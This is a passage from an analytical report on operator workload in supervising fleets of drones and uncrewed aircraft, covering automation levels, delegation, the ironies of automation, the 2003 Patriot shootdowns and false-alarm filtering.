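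Eye tracking helps explain the gap. Pilots spent 71 percent of their display-viewing time on the map of crewed aircraft and only 24 percent on Wing's own drones. In the session with 76 drones, each pilot looked at the drone display for less than ten minutes in total. At the 1.4 seconds per drone assumed in ASSURE's model, ten minutes is enough to check the whole fleet only five or six times in an hour. The pilots were evidently not inspecting the drones one by one, so adding drones did not give them much more to look at.

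Their utilisation was probably low as well. In the second session the pilots averaged 206 clicks, questions and other actions. If each took three seconds, they would have been busy for 17 percent of the hour.

Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they write that these "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones are bad for a pilot's performance. Every pilot had the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice that may have hidden some of the extra difficulty. With only six people, the test could also have missed an effect that a larger one would find. And the pilots never had to rescue a drone, which is the kind of work that grows with the size of the fleet.

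The narrower conclusion, that the number of drones matters little when they need almost nothing from the pilot, is much easier to accept. Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess modelled a pilot with a large delivery fleet and found something similar. The number of drones had a small effect, and the visual and mental demands of particular tasks seemed to matter more. Sadler and Brandt noted in a NASA presentation that performance has often declined as the number of vehicles rose, but that the number a person can handle depends largely on the automation and the tasks. Both views fit Wing's results.

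The pilots' high scores for situation awareness, 93 percent correct in the first session and 96 percent in the second, are weak evidence because the questions were easy. When no crewed aircraft posed a threat, a pilot could name any aircraft on the map and be right. The correct answer to the other questions was nearly always "no". A pilot who named an aircraft at random and otherwise always said "no" would have got at least 14 of the 18 questions right.

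The bad weather was a harder test because it was the one event that required the pilots to stop the operation. In the first session, four of the six had apparently not noticed or responded to the new weather report more than two minutes after it appeared, and three still had not after more than five minutes. These pilots had a light workload and high scores. They did better in the second session, when they had a good idea of what was coming. The change may have been easier to miss because the researchers showed the weather as coded text on a slide instead of using the pilots' normal tools.

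Oregon State University planned a second phase to test factors that seemed more likely to cause trouble, such as a larger area or more varied geography. In October 2025, the university's *Aiming for Safer Skies through UAS research* described findings only on the number of drones, crewed aircraft and weather, the subjects of the first phase.

### Too little to do

The Wing pilots were much closer to having too little work than too much. They rated their own workload at an average of 18 to 24 out of 100, depending on the session, and the researchers counted anything below 20 as underload. The OFFSET trial had used a threshold of 25. Sensor estimates of workload for one group of Wing pilots averaged just below 25 during their last quiet ten minutes, which would have counted as underload in the OFFSET trial.

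Underload is a separate limit because reducing the number of vehicles does not fix it. When nothing happens for a long time, people's attention drifts, and they may need several minutes to notice a problem and work out what led to it. Hart (2010) studied this at MIT in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, using a simulated network of vehicles that searched for, tracked and destroyed targets with the help of an automated planner.

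Cummings and three colleagues published a related experiment in 2013, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Participants supervised simulated vehicles for four hours and had to give input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. If each input took 30 seconds, utilisation would have been about 2 to 5 percent.

On average, participants were distracted for almost half the session. The best performer paid attention for most of it, but the second-best scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. This person looked back at the system at regular intervals, often enough to help when necessary. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session.

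The result suggests that nobody should expect an operator to watch a quiet screen for hours, and that short breaks in attention can be harmless, depending on what the operator might miss. A three-minute delay matters little when a vehicle is waiting for a new search area, but it could lead to a collision when a drone is heading for a helicopter.

A planner who relied on utilisation alone might assign one person too many vehicles. By that measure, someone who is busy 5 percent of the time could take on 14 times as many before reaching the 70 percent limit. The extra vehicles might relieve the boredom, but far more would be left waiting whenever they all needed help at once.

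One-hour sessions like Wing's cannot show how attention holds up late in a long shift. The OFFSET shifts lasted up to three and a half hours, but they were rarely quiet. The four-hour experiment is the most relevant to long surveillance flights, although no lives or real aircraft depended on its participants.

### Why the numbers range from two to a hundred

The studies disagree much less than their vehicle counts suggest, because they tested different jobs.

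| Study | People | Vehicles per person | The person's job | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon, Wickens and Chang, 2005 | 36 pilots | 1 or 2 | Guide aircraft, search for targets, watch for faults | Tasks interfered; sound alerts or an autopilot helped |
| Cummings and Guerlain, 2007 | 42 Navy personnel | 8, 12 or 16 missiles | Redirect missiles to urgent targets | Performance and awareness fell with 16 |
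| Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010 | 74 participants | A mixed team | Supervise different kinds of vehicle | Vehicles waited longer as operators got busier |
| Cummings and colleagues, 2013 | Participants in four-hour sessions | A group of vehicles | Give input every 10 to 30 minutes | Distracted almost half the time |
| Adams and colleagues, OFFSET | 2 developers | About 100, some simulated | Choose tactics for groups | Overload in 3.1% of estimates |
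| Adams and colleagues, Wing | 6 delivery pilots | 27 to 76 on average | Watch for aircraft and bad weather, pause flights | Workload unchanged; some missed the weather |
| Oregon State University, wildfire | Certified pilots | 4 | Direct aircraft, use the radio, avoid traffic | Coped, but worse when avoiding other aircraft |
| Hunt and colleagues | 34 people online | 4 to 24 | Spot which drone vanished | Accuracy fell after large increases |

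In the 2005 experiment, each extra aircraft added a route, a search and a set of faults to manage. The OFFSET commander could send ten more drones on a search with the same order. Wing's pilots mainly watched the airspace that all their drones shared, so an extra drone added hardly any decisions.

OFFSET and commercial delivery also have different standards for success. The OFFSET swarm could lose dozens of cheap robots and still complete its mission, but a delivery company can't accept even one collision with a crewed aircraft. If DARPA had required every robot to return undamaged, the commander would have had to monitor individual vehicles and could surely have managed far fewer of them.

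Better software has made the vehicle counts from 2005 and 2007 poor guides to a system built today, but people can still look at only one place at a time and lose track during interruptions. Several of the Wing pilots missed a line of text even though their drones were far more capable than any in 2005.

If CMCC operators supervise several types of aircraft on separate missions, their work will probably resemble the wildfire simulation more than Wing's deliveries. They would have to handle changing orders, radio calls and aircraft that cannot wait on the ground. Four aircraft would then be a more realistic starting point for a trial than 76, though the CMCC's software may remove some of the work that kept the wildfire pilots busy.

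## What work does autonomy take off the operator?

In the wildfire simulation, automation steered the pilots' four aircraft, but the pilots still had to answer the radio and keep clear of traffic. Automation can help with any task either by lengthening neglect time, so that a vehicle needs attention less often, or by shortening interaction time, so that each intervention takes less effort.

### From steering to fault handling

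*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes the control of an uncrewed aircraft as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying steadily, the next guides it along a route, and the outermost manages the mission and the sensors. The inner loops take priority because an aircraft that is about to stall can't carry out its mission, such as searching a road.

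Automating the steering probably increases neglect time the most, from a few seconds to as long as the course stays safe. In all the experiments that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, automation handled the basic control of the vehicle's motion, even where pilots had to guide it along its route. Some organisations still insisted that a person "fly" the aircraft, which the reviewers attributed to culture because the technology to automate it already existed.

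Collision avoidance lengthens neglect time only if the vehicle carries on working afterwards. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, built a simulator in which drones inspect buildings and resolve conflicts between their routes without help, but a near-collision could still interrupt a drone's automatic inspection. A drone that stops in mid-air is safe but gets nothing done, so it may need the operator as soon as a drone without avoidance software would.

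Route planning mainly shortens interaction time, because the operator only has to choose a destination. If the software also finds a new route when the first one closes, neglect time increases. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many* describes a control system for three to six air and ground vehicles that simplifies sensor commands in a similar way. The operator asks for a camera on a target instead of telling a robot to drive ten metres north-east and turn to face south-east.

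Assigning vehicles to tasks takes longer as the fleet grows, because the operator has more distances, fuel levels and sensors to compare. Software can compare them almost instantly, but it may not account for why one task matters more than another. In a study by Cummings, How and colleagues, people guided an automated planner that assigned vehicles to search for, track and attack targets. Human guidance improved performance by up to 50 percent, though it made no significant difference to tasks that required fast, precise calculation. Assignment may be the most important task to automate at the CMCC if its operators send orders to crews elsewhere.

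Software that searches sensor data can let an operator ignore a camera until something appears on it. The operator then has to look, so the interaction may be no shorter. In the experiment by Dixon, Wickens and Chang, sound alerts helped pilots only with the tasks they concerned, while automation such as an autopilot also helped with other tasks. This is probably partly because an autopilot frees the pilot's eyes, while an alert only directs them. Grant Taylor, a US Army researcher, described operators of several aircraft as "drowning in data, starved for information" at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *DoD R&D Efforts in Ground-Control Systems* (2018).

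Automatic responses to faults often just give the operator more time to fix the problem. In the simulator that Xu and colleagues built, a drone with a low battery flew home, and one that lost its satellite positioning could hold its position. One pilot described then having to fly the drone by hand to a more open space and restart the automatic inspection.

### Which part of the task does the software do?

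"Automatic fault handling" could mean that software only detects a fault, or that it also chooses a response and carries it out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes such cases by dividing automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

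Suppose a drone's battery is draining too fast. Sensors measure the charge and the wind speed, and software calculates from these that the drone will run out of power two minutes before it gets home. A person or the software then chooses a nearer roof to land on, and the drone flies there. A designer might automate every step except the choice of roof, because people could be standing there.

The stages affect different parts of interaction time. Suppose an operator spends 30 seconds on each interaction with an aircraft, with 15 seconds for understanding its situation, 10 for deciding what to do and 5 for entering commands. With a neglect time of 240 seconds, the simple formula gives a fan-out of 9. Automating the commands raises it to between 10 and 11. Automating the analysis raises it to 17 if the operator can trust the result without checking it.

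Many researchers describe how much a computer helps an operator choose an action using a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues simplified it to six levels. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At the second it offers all the options, and at the third it offers a shortlist. At the fourth, called management by consent, it suggests one action and carries it out if the operator approves. At the fifth, called management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. At the highest level, it decides and acts without the operator.

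### Approval or veto?

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in a simulation where one person controlled up to four aircraft. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, who also drew on a 2004 follow-up study, management by consent produced the best performance scores, the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust. When the automation became less reliable, people trusted it less as the number of aircraft rose, but taking an active part in planning and carrying out decisions helped restore their trust.

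Cummings and Mitchell's experiment also used four aircraft but suggested the opposite, since delays reduced estimated capacity least under management by exception. The attacks had a tight schedule, so waiting for approval could seriously hurt performance.

Both arrangements become difficult when the operator is busy. In the queueing example with nine aircraft, the operator took an average of 57 seconds to reach each call. If proposals joined the same queue, management by consent would delay each decision by about that long. Management by exception would avoid the delay, but with a 30-second veto period, like the one Cummings and Mitchell used, many actions would go ahead before the operator had looked at them.

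Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared how many vehicles people had handled at different levels of automation. They included experiments already described, as well as Dunlap's work on armed aircraft whose plans the operator could accept, reject or replace, and work by Lewis and colleagues on flying munitions that search an area for targets.

| Study | Help with navigation | Help with mission decisions | Most vehicles per person |
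|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon, Wickens and Chang, without aids | None | None | 1 |
| Dixon, Wickens and Chang, with autopilot | Consent | None | 2 |
| Ruff and colleagues | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Dunlap | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Cummings and colleagues | Consent | Shortlist or consent | 5 |
| Lewis and colleagues | Fully automatic | Consent or exception | 8 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Fully automatic | Consent | 12 |

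The reviewers noted that operator capacity clustered at four or five vehicles under management by consent and rose to between eight and twelve only with more automation. The evidence for the cluster is weakened because Ruff and colleagues never gave any operator more than four aircraft. The reviewers also assigned the automation levels afterward, to simulator studies that had different aims.

Even so, the last row suggests automating navigation fully before taking away the operator's approval of targets. The operators with twelve missiles still approved decisions about targets but had no navigation to do. This is easier with missiles than with aircraft, since missiles fly fast and leave little time for intervention anyway.

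### Calling a play

Under both consent and exception, the software makes a proposal and the operator responds. In delegation, the operator starts by asking for a result and leaves some or all of the details to the software. Chris Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed this idea around named "plays", like the rehearsed moves of a sports team. "Watch this building" might be a play in which the software sends an aircraft, chooses its circling pattern and points its camera.

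In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (2018), Fern, Draper and colleagues compared plays with manual control. Each of six pairs of young men shared three or five simulated aircraft. The men regularly played video games but had never operated an uncrewed aircraft. One man in each pair watched a city building and the other a suburban road. They had to mark civilian vehicles, follow military ones, attack any that acquired a gun and answer text messages.

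Participants could use three plays: watching a place, patrolling a road and preparing an attack. The attack play pointed the cameras at the target and put a laser and a missile on standby, but the participant still had to switch on the laser and fire. In the city, the average time for an attack fell from about 65 seconds under manual control to 33 seconds with plays. Participants also marked 66 percent of civilian vehicles correctly with plays, compared with 58 percent without.

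The benefit to the whole job was less clear. With plays, participants answered 55 percent of messages, compared with 64 percent under manual control. Their total scores averaged 66 percent of the maximum with plays and 62 percent under manual control, but neither this difference nor the difference in workload ratings was statistically significant. The paper's abstract says that plays produced better performance overall, but the scores support this only against a third condition, which offered aids for managing the cameras. The trials lasted eight minutes and involved 12 people, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

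The Air Force Research Laboratory built a much larger system called IMPACT, which let one person direct a team of air, ground and sea vehicles defending a military base. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues summarised the project in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017).

When the operator asks IMPACT for air surveillance of a building, one program recommends a vehicle by comparing travel time, fuel use and conditions such as the weather. Another finds the quickest route that avoids forbidden areas. The operator sees the plan on a map before confirming it and can change the details, for example by asking for a different sensor because of fog that isn't in the software's data. The operator can also ignore the plays and control a vehicle by hand.

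The first experiment mainly tested the design. Six people completed a 20-minute mission with six vehicles and 13 plays. In the second, eight people with relevant military experience worked with 12 vehicles and 25 plays. After a full day of training, each person did two one-hour missions with IMPACT and two with a control station that represented the best existing technology but had no plays. With IMPACT, they did better on several measures of mission performance and needed significantly fewer mouse clicks. They also found it more usable.

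The participants called 388 plays in 16 hours, or about 24 an hour. With 12 vehicles, that is about two an hour for each. If each play took one minute of effort, the operator would be busy 40 percent of the time and could use the rest to handle messages and unexpected events. An operator who had to direct every turn would not have had that time.

However, a sensor operator at another station interpreted the vehicles' pictures. Counting that person makes the operator-to-vehicle ratio 2:12, not 1:12. IMPACT is still useful evidence for a centre with a mixed fleet like the CMCC's, because the 2007 review had found no experiments on one person controlling different types of uncrewed vehicle. The Air Force has not said publicly whether the CMCC uses plays.

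### One order for a group

A play for one vehicle shortens one interaction, while an order to a group can replace dozens. Suppose an operator redirects every vehicle in a fleet six times an hour, and each separate order takes 20 seconds. Orders then take two minutes per vehicle each hour. If each vehicle also has a fault every five hours that takes three minutes to fix, faults add an average of 36 seconds per vehicle each hour. At that rate, one operator can handle at most 23 vehicles.

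Now suppose one order redirects the whole fleet and takes a minute, whatever the fleet's size. The orders take six minutes an hour, leaving 54 for faults, enough for 90 vehicles. These limits assume no spare time or waiting, so real limits would be lower.

Faults now set the limit. If software handles nine out of ten of them, the limit rises from 90 vehicles to 900 with group orders, but only from 23 to 29 with separate orders. A centre that automates fault handling but still commands every vehicle separately may therefore gain little.

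Group command loses some of its advantage when the group divides. If the 90 vehicles split into three teams that each need their own orders, giving those orders takes 18 minutes an hour and the limit falls to 70 vehicles. Group command loses more of its advantage when the operator has to deal with a single vehicle. An air traffic controller may tell one drone to descend, or a commander may want the picture from the only drone behind a particular building. The operator then has to find that vehicle, work out what it was doing and decide whether the rest can continue without it.

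At the workshop recorded by the National Academies, Miller said that users cannot effectively control individual vehicles in a swarm. He expected aircraft in ordinary US airspace to need individual attention, so he thought operators would have to be able to command them at several levels of grouping. Adams and colleagues studied a commander of about 100 robots who could work mostly with groups, partly because losing some of the robots was acceptable.

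DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme developed software for teams of aircraft under one mission commander. The commander set the goals, and the aircraft shared information and divided up the work. If jamming cut the link, the aircraft could continue the mission based on the information they had.

This kind of autonomy has to make neglect time last at least as long as the interruption. The commander can't correct anything during that time, so the original order has to anticipate more. An order to search a valley may be sensible when given but dangerous twenty minutes later if friendly troops have moved in. Telling the aircraft when to stop or turn back would take longer at the start, but it might prevent a mistake that nobody could correct later.

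Johns Hopkins APL's *Advanced Intelligence for Autonomous Tactical Behaviors* describes a demonstration in which a team of robots, starting with limited information about the area, had to reach a place without opposing forces detecting them. The goal belonged to the group, since any robot that was detected could give the others away. The demonstration concerned the robots' behaviour, not the workload of anyone supervising them.

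*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent and much larger system, in which software from the company MSBAI coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. People set the goals and limits, approve "consequential actions" and can override the software. If each aircraft needed one approval an hour, a single supervisor would have to approve an action every 18 seconds. The number of aircraft a person could supervise would therefore depend on how many actions counted as consequential and whether one approval could cover a whole team.

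### Orders in speech and text

IMPACT accepted orders by speech, mouse and touch, so the Air Force Research Laboratory could see which people preferred. In the second experiment, participants called 385 of the 388 plays with the mouse, three by speech and none by touch. The speech software got about 23 percent of words wrong even when people used phrases it was meant to recognise. If the errors were independent, it would have recognised only about one in four five-word commands correctly.

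Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but confirmation was also a problem. Two people called a play by voice, forgot to confirm it and went on to other plays. The spoken plays took an average of 14 minutes to complete. Speech was more popular for questions, such as which vehicle could reach the flight line fastest. A question needs no confirmation, and the operator can ask it while looking at something else.

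Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could free operators from learning set phrases. Grosvenor and colleagues use them in GURU to translate what a person wants into a structured form that other software can check. The language models make no consequential decisions. A separate program checks each consequential action against fixed limits, and physics software or another validated method makes the final decision.

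This arrangement can stop many unsafe plans, but it may let through a safe plan that doesn't follow the operator's instructions. Suppose an operator types, "Photograph the bridge by 14:30, but keep out of the valley." The language model records the bridge and the deadline but omits the instruction to avoid the valley. If the valley is not closed airspace and the aircraft has enough fuel, a route through it would pass every check. The operator can catch the mistake only by comparing the software's version of the order with what they meant, which uses up some of the time saved by giving the order in plain language.

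The strongest measured results for GURU come from other fields, mainly simulating airflow and tracking objects in space. In a test where it operated a program that displays scientific data, improvements raised its success rate from 55 to 75 percent. The figure of 200 aircraft is the size of a simulated team, not a measure of how often the software would misunderstand an order or how much effort it would save an operator.

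### New displays

A better display can shorten the time an operator spends finding out what is happening, without any change to the vehicles. Morrison, Ewart and colleagues, in *Development of Control Station Human-Machine Interface (CaSHMI) for Unmanned Systems*, describe a US Navy display that summarizes every vehicle and reveals more detail on request, so an operator working on one vehicle can still monitor the others.

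The Navy team compared the display with alternatives using a model of how quickly people perceive, think and move. The model predicted improvements in adjusting a vehicle's height and speed and in monitoring routes, but no gain in changing how an aircraft circles. Live demonstrations in 2016 showed that operators could use the display with real aircraft and underwater vehicles, but the estimates of time saved came from the model.

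The Air Force Research Laboratory's BOAR project, which controls several small drones beyond the operator's sight, is also at the demonstration stage. At a 2024 air show at Travis Air Force Base in California, the team combined video from drones and fixed cameras in one display. AFRL (2024) reports that three Air Force organisations were considering the system as a basis for their own drone operations, but gives no figures for its effect on workload.

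Xu and colleagues report measured results for FleetScape, in which a headset shows the pilot a three-dimensional model of the buildings and drones, as if on a table in the room. The pilot can walk around the model, enlarge one building, or select a drone and fly it by hand while the others continue automatically. An early version zoomed in sharply and followed the selected drone, but pilots said this made them lose track of the wider mission, so the designers made the movement gentler.

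Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, each did three seven-minute inspections, with 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. The researchers paused the simulation three times in each session, hid the display and asked the pilots about the mission and the drones.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission, out of 100 | 76 | 71 | 70 |
| Awareness of the drones' condition, out of 100 | 86 | 63 | 61 |
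| Workload rating, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones effectively while maintaining situation awareness. The scores only partly support this, because awareness of the drones' condition fell sharply between five and ten drones and hardly changed after that. Ten drones covered almost twice as much of the buildings as five, so a supervisor interested mainly in coverage might accept the lower awareness, but one responsible for keeping drones away from people probably would not.

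Some of the drop in coverage per drone at 15 drones may have come from a shortage of inspection points rather than an overloaded pilot. The buildings had only 532 points, and the 15 drones covered about 480 of them. Matching the five-drone fleet's coverage per drone would have required 594.

The study did not compare the headset with an ordinary screen, so it cannot show how much the three-dimensional view helped. Pilots had time to improve the routes with five drones, but with 15 they tended to leave the drones alone unless something went wrong. One licensed pilot said of real flights, "10 will be pushing it, 15 I only do in a simulator". Two pilots wanted to group the drones, for example by building. With five buildings to inspect, they would have had five groups to follow instead of 15 drones.

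## What new work and new errors does autonomy create?

The pilots who supervised 15 simulated drones in FleetScape tended to leave them alone unless something went wrong. That saves effort as long as the software can handle the situation, but when it can't, a pilot has to take over a drone they have hardly looked at, and may be out of practice at flying one by hand.

### The ironies of automation

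In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial plant can add to the operator's difficulties instead of removing them.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which are often the easier ones. This leaves the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. A once-experienced operator who has only watched a machine do this for years may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often.

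An operator who takes over also has to know what the process is doing. Before automation, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the plant. A sudden failure leaves no time for this. Taking over is also likely to be harder than making a normal adjustment, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to step in, may require the most spending on training.

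Monitoring the automation is no easier. A company installs automation because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check it. People can keep an effective watch for only about half an hour on something that hardly changes, so an alarm has to do the monitoring, and someone then has to notice if the alarm breaks.

These claims came from reasoning rather than experiment, and they apply less to machines that can stop safely. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. A small drone over empty fields may be able to land if there is doubt, but a large aircraft over a war zone usually can't.

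### One aircraft out of ten

Suppose an operator has watched ten aircraft for an hour without having to intervene. One is slowly losing engine power, but its autopilot keeps it level by opening the throttle, so nothing on the map looks wrong. When the throttle can open no further, the aircraft starts to sink and an alarm sounds.

An aircraft 1,500 metres above the ground and sinking at five metres a second will reach the ground in five minutes. The operator needs 20 seconds to find the right aircraft on the display, a minute to work out that the engine is at fault, and another minute and a half to compare places to land. That leaves just over two minutes to get there. Someone flying the aircraft by hand would probably have noticed much earlier that it needed more and more throttle.

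Meanwhile, if each of the other nine aircraft needs help after 240 seconds on average, as in the earlier queueing example, about six of them will need it before the five minutes are up.

An alarm that sounded when the throttle began to creep would give the operator more time. But throttles also creep for harmless reasons, such as a headwind, so the operator would have more alarms to judge.

### Four errors that are easy to confuse

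After an accident, investigators may write that the operator "failed to monitor" the system. That phrase can cover at least four different errors.

Complacency means checking the automation too little because it has worked well so far. For example, an operator might spend the first month comparing the fuel gauges of ten aircraft with their flight plans every ten minutes. The figures always match, so the operator checks less often. When a gauge later sticks at 60 percent, the operator doesn't notice until the engine stops.

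Automation bias means trusting the software over other evidence. For example, an operator might approve a flight to photograph a bridge because the software proposed it, although the weather display shows ice along the route. An operator might also see smoke on a camera picture but assume that all is well because no alarm has sounded. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts make these mistakes too and that training has not prevented them.

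An operator can lose situation awareness even when they don't trust the software too much. For example, the software swaps two aircraft between a northern and a southern road while the operator spends four minutes on a broken camera. A headquarters then asks for a closer look at the northern road, and the operator sends the order to the aircraft that has just left it.

Mode confusion means being wrong about what the automation is set to do next. For example, if two aircraft of different makes lose their radio links, the operator may expect both to circle and wait, when one is set to fly home through airspace where the operator has just sent a third aircraft. Mixed fleets like the CMCC's seem especially prone to this error, though the Air Force has not published any such incident there. Paying closer attention would help a complacent operator, but it may not help one who misunderstands what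 the aircraft is set to do.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If the argument about lost practice is right, people with more automation should do better while it works and worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation generally went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance after a failure. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down completely. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a complete breakdown, and five of those found that more automation made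 it worse.

The harm looked greatest when software chose actions as well as analysing information. The correlation with performance after a breakdown then averaged −0.90. That figure seems to rest on only two experiments, and most of the 18 experiments used students, so it is a weak reason to let software analyse everything while people keep making the choices.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a nuclear plant simulator. They found no degree-of-automation trade-off and concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

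Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a different kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed while the software guiding the operators kept working, and good guidance ought to help with a broken valve. They also noted that the experiment may have had too few crews to reveal a difference, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. They accepted that the effect's relevance to real workplaces was unresolved.

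The objection about the valve is convincing, and the same distinction applies to uncrewed aircraft. If an engine fails but the planning software still works, more automation will probably help the operator find somewhere to land. But if the planning software fails, the operator has to take over a job the software has been doing for months. A trial that included only engine failures could therefore make a highly automated system look safer than it is.

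### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system can work in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, an arrangement called management by exception.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The system had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that these were two of the 11 Patriot engagements American units made in the campaign, or 18 percent. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) reports that nobody was hurt.

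The second shootdown is a clear example of mode confusion. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which kept it from firing. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the display. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but had forgotten or never knew that the system was in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with long experience working on the system, describes the incident in *Patriot Wars*.

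The standby arrangement was meant as a safeguard, but it contributed to the accident. It turned an order to get ready into an order to fire, and at least one person in the chain did not realise this.

Automation bias also contributed. Tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Crews practised fixed drills in a culture that Hawley sums up as "trusting the system without question". The Army had also reduced the crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War.

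An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as evidence that faults in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. The crews' errors can also be part of the explanation, since designers and trainers had made those errors more likely years before. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system, likewise considers an organisation's policies and procedures as well as the individual operator.

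Manual control was not an easy alternative because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct every step of the defence. The other nine engagements succeeded. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the system's performance in missile defence a "substantial success". The board still recommended giving operators more control over each engagement.

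### Sixty alerts an hour

False alarms are rarely as dangerous as the one that led to the loss of the F/A-18, but they take up a lot of time. Suppose an operator supervises ten aircraft, each producing six alerts an hour, and 5 percent of the alerts are real. The operator gets 60 alerts an hour, of which three are real. If each takes 20 seconds to check, the operator spends 20 minutes of every hour on alerts, 19 of them on false ones.

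Software can produce this result even if it is right most of the time. Suppose it checks each aircraft once a minute, for a total of 600 checks an hour, and catches all three real problems. If it also raises 57 false alarms, it is still right in 90.5 percent of its checks. Most of its alerts are false because real problems are rare.

Reliability figures for alarms are therefore easy to misread. Wickens and Dixon estimated in 2007 that an aid with a reliability below about 70 percent is worse than none. The software in this example is right in 90.5 percent of all its checks but in only 5 percent of its alerts, and the operator sees only the alerts.

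An operator who is short of time will start to skip some alerts. If three of the alerts in an hour are real problems, checking a random half of them all gives only a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. In practice, operators would probably skip the kinds of alert that have usually been false, which could include a rare but deadly one such as an engine fire.

Making the software less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more real problems. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) compared the two kinds of error. Forty participants managed four simulated ground robots with help from RoboLeader, a program that suggested new routes when conditions changed. They also had to find armed enemies in the camera pictures, watch gauges and answer questions. For some participants, RoboLeader suggested unnecessary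 route changes, and for others it missed events that required a route change.

Participants whose software gave false alarms made about 97 percent of the necessary route changes, compared with about 71 percent for those whose software missed events. They also found more enemies, but they answered about 20 percent of the situation awareness questions correctly, compared with about 35 percent in the other group.

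This does not mean that designers should always prefer false alarms. Participants could recognise a false alarm by looking for a symbol on the map, which is much quicker than studying a video. The group whose software overlooked events also had to deal with twice as many real events.

The same results may include a sign of complacency. In its least reliable form, RoboLeader suggested changes for only two of ten events, yet participants made about two thirds of the changes, so they must have handled at least four events without its help. In a more reliable form, it suggested changes for eight of the ten events, and participants made 76 percent of the changes. Unless they rejected good suggestions, they handled almost none of the events it missed.

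### Who checks the filter?

An AI assistant could filter the 60 alerts and show only those that seem important. Suppose it hides 90 percent of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5 percent of the real ones. The operator then sees fewer than nine alerts an hour, a third of them real, and spends about three minutes on them instead of 20.

The filter also hides one real problem every six hours and 40 minutes on average, or about one per shift. The operator cannot notice these problems because nothing appears on the screen.

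Someone else could check a sample of the hidden alerts. There are about 51 an hour, so a person checking every tenth one would look at about five an hour and find a real problem only once in 67 hours. People do this kind of watching badly. It would be more efficient to test the filter on recordings of known faults and count how many it lets through, though this would not show how it handles faults nobody has seen before.

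Filtering alarms did not help in an experiment by Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011), *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*. Participants directed a team of search-and-rescue robots and saw no alarms, all alarms, or only the most important alarm. The three groups did not differ in how much area they searched or how many victims they found, but those who saw all the alarms noticed failed robots and victims who came into view faster. This is evidence against hiding useful alarms, though a filter may still be worthwhile when 95 percent of the alarms are false.

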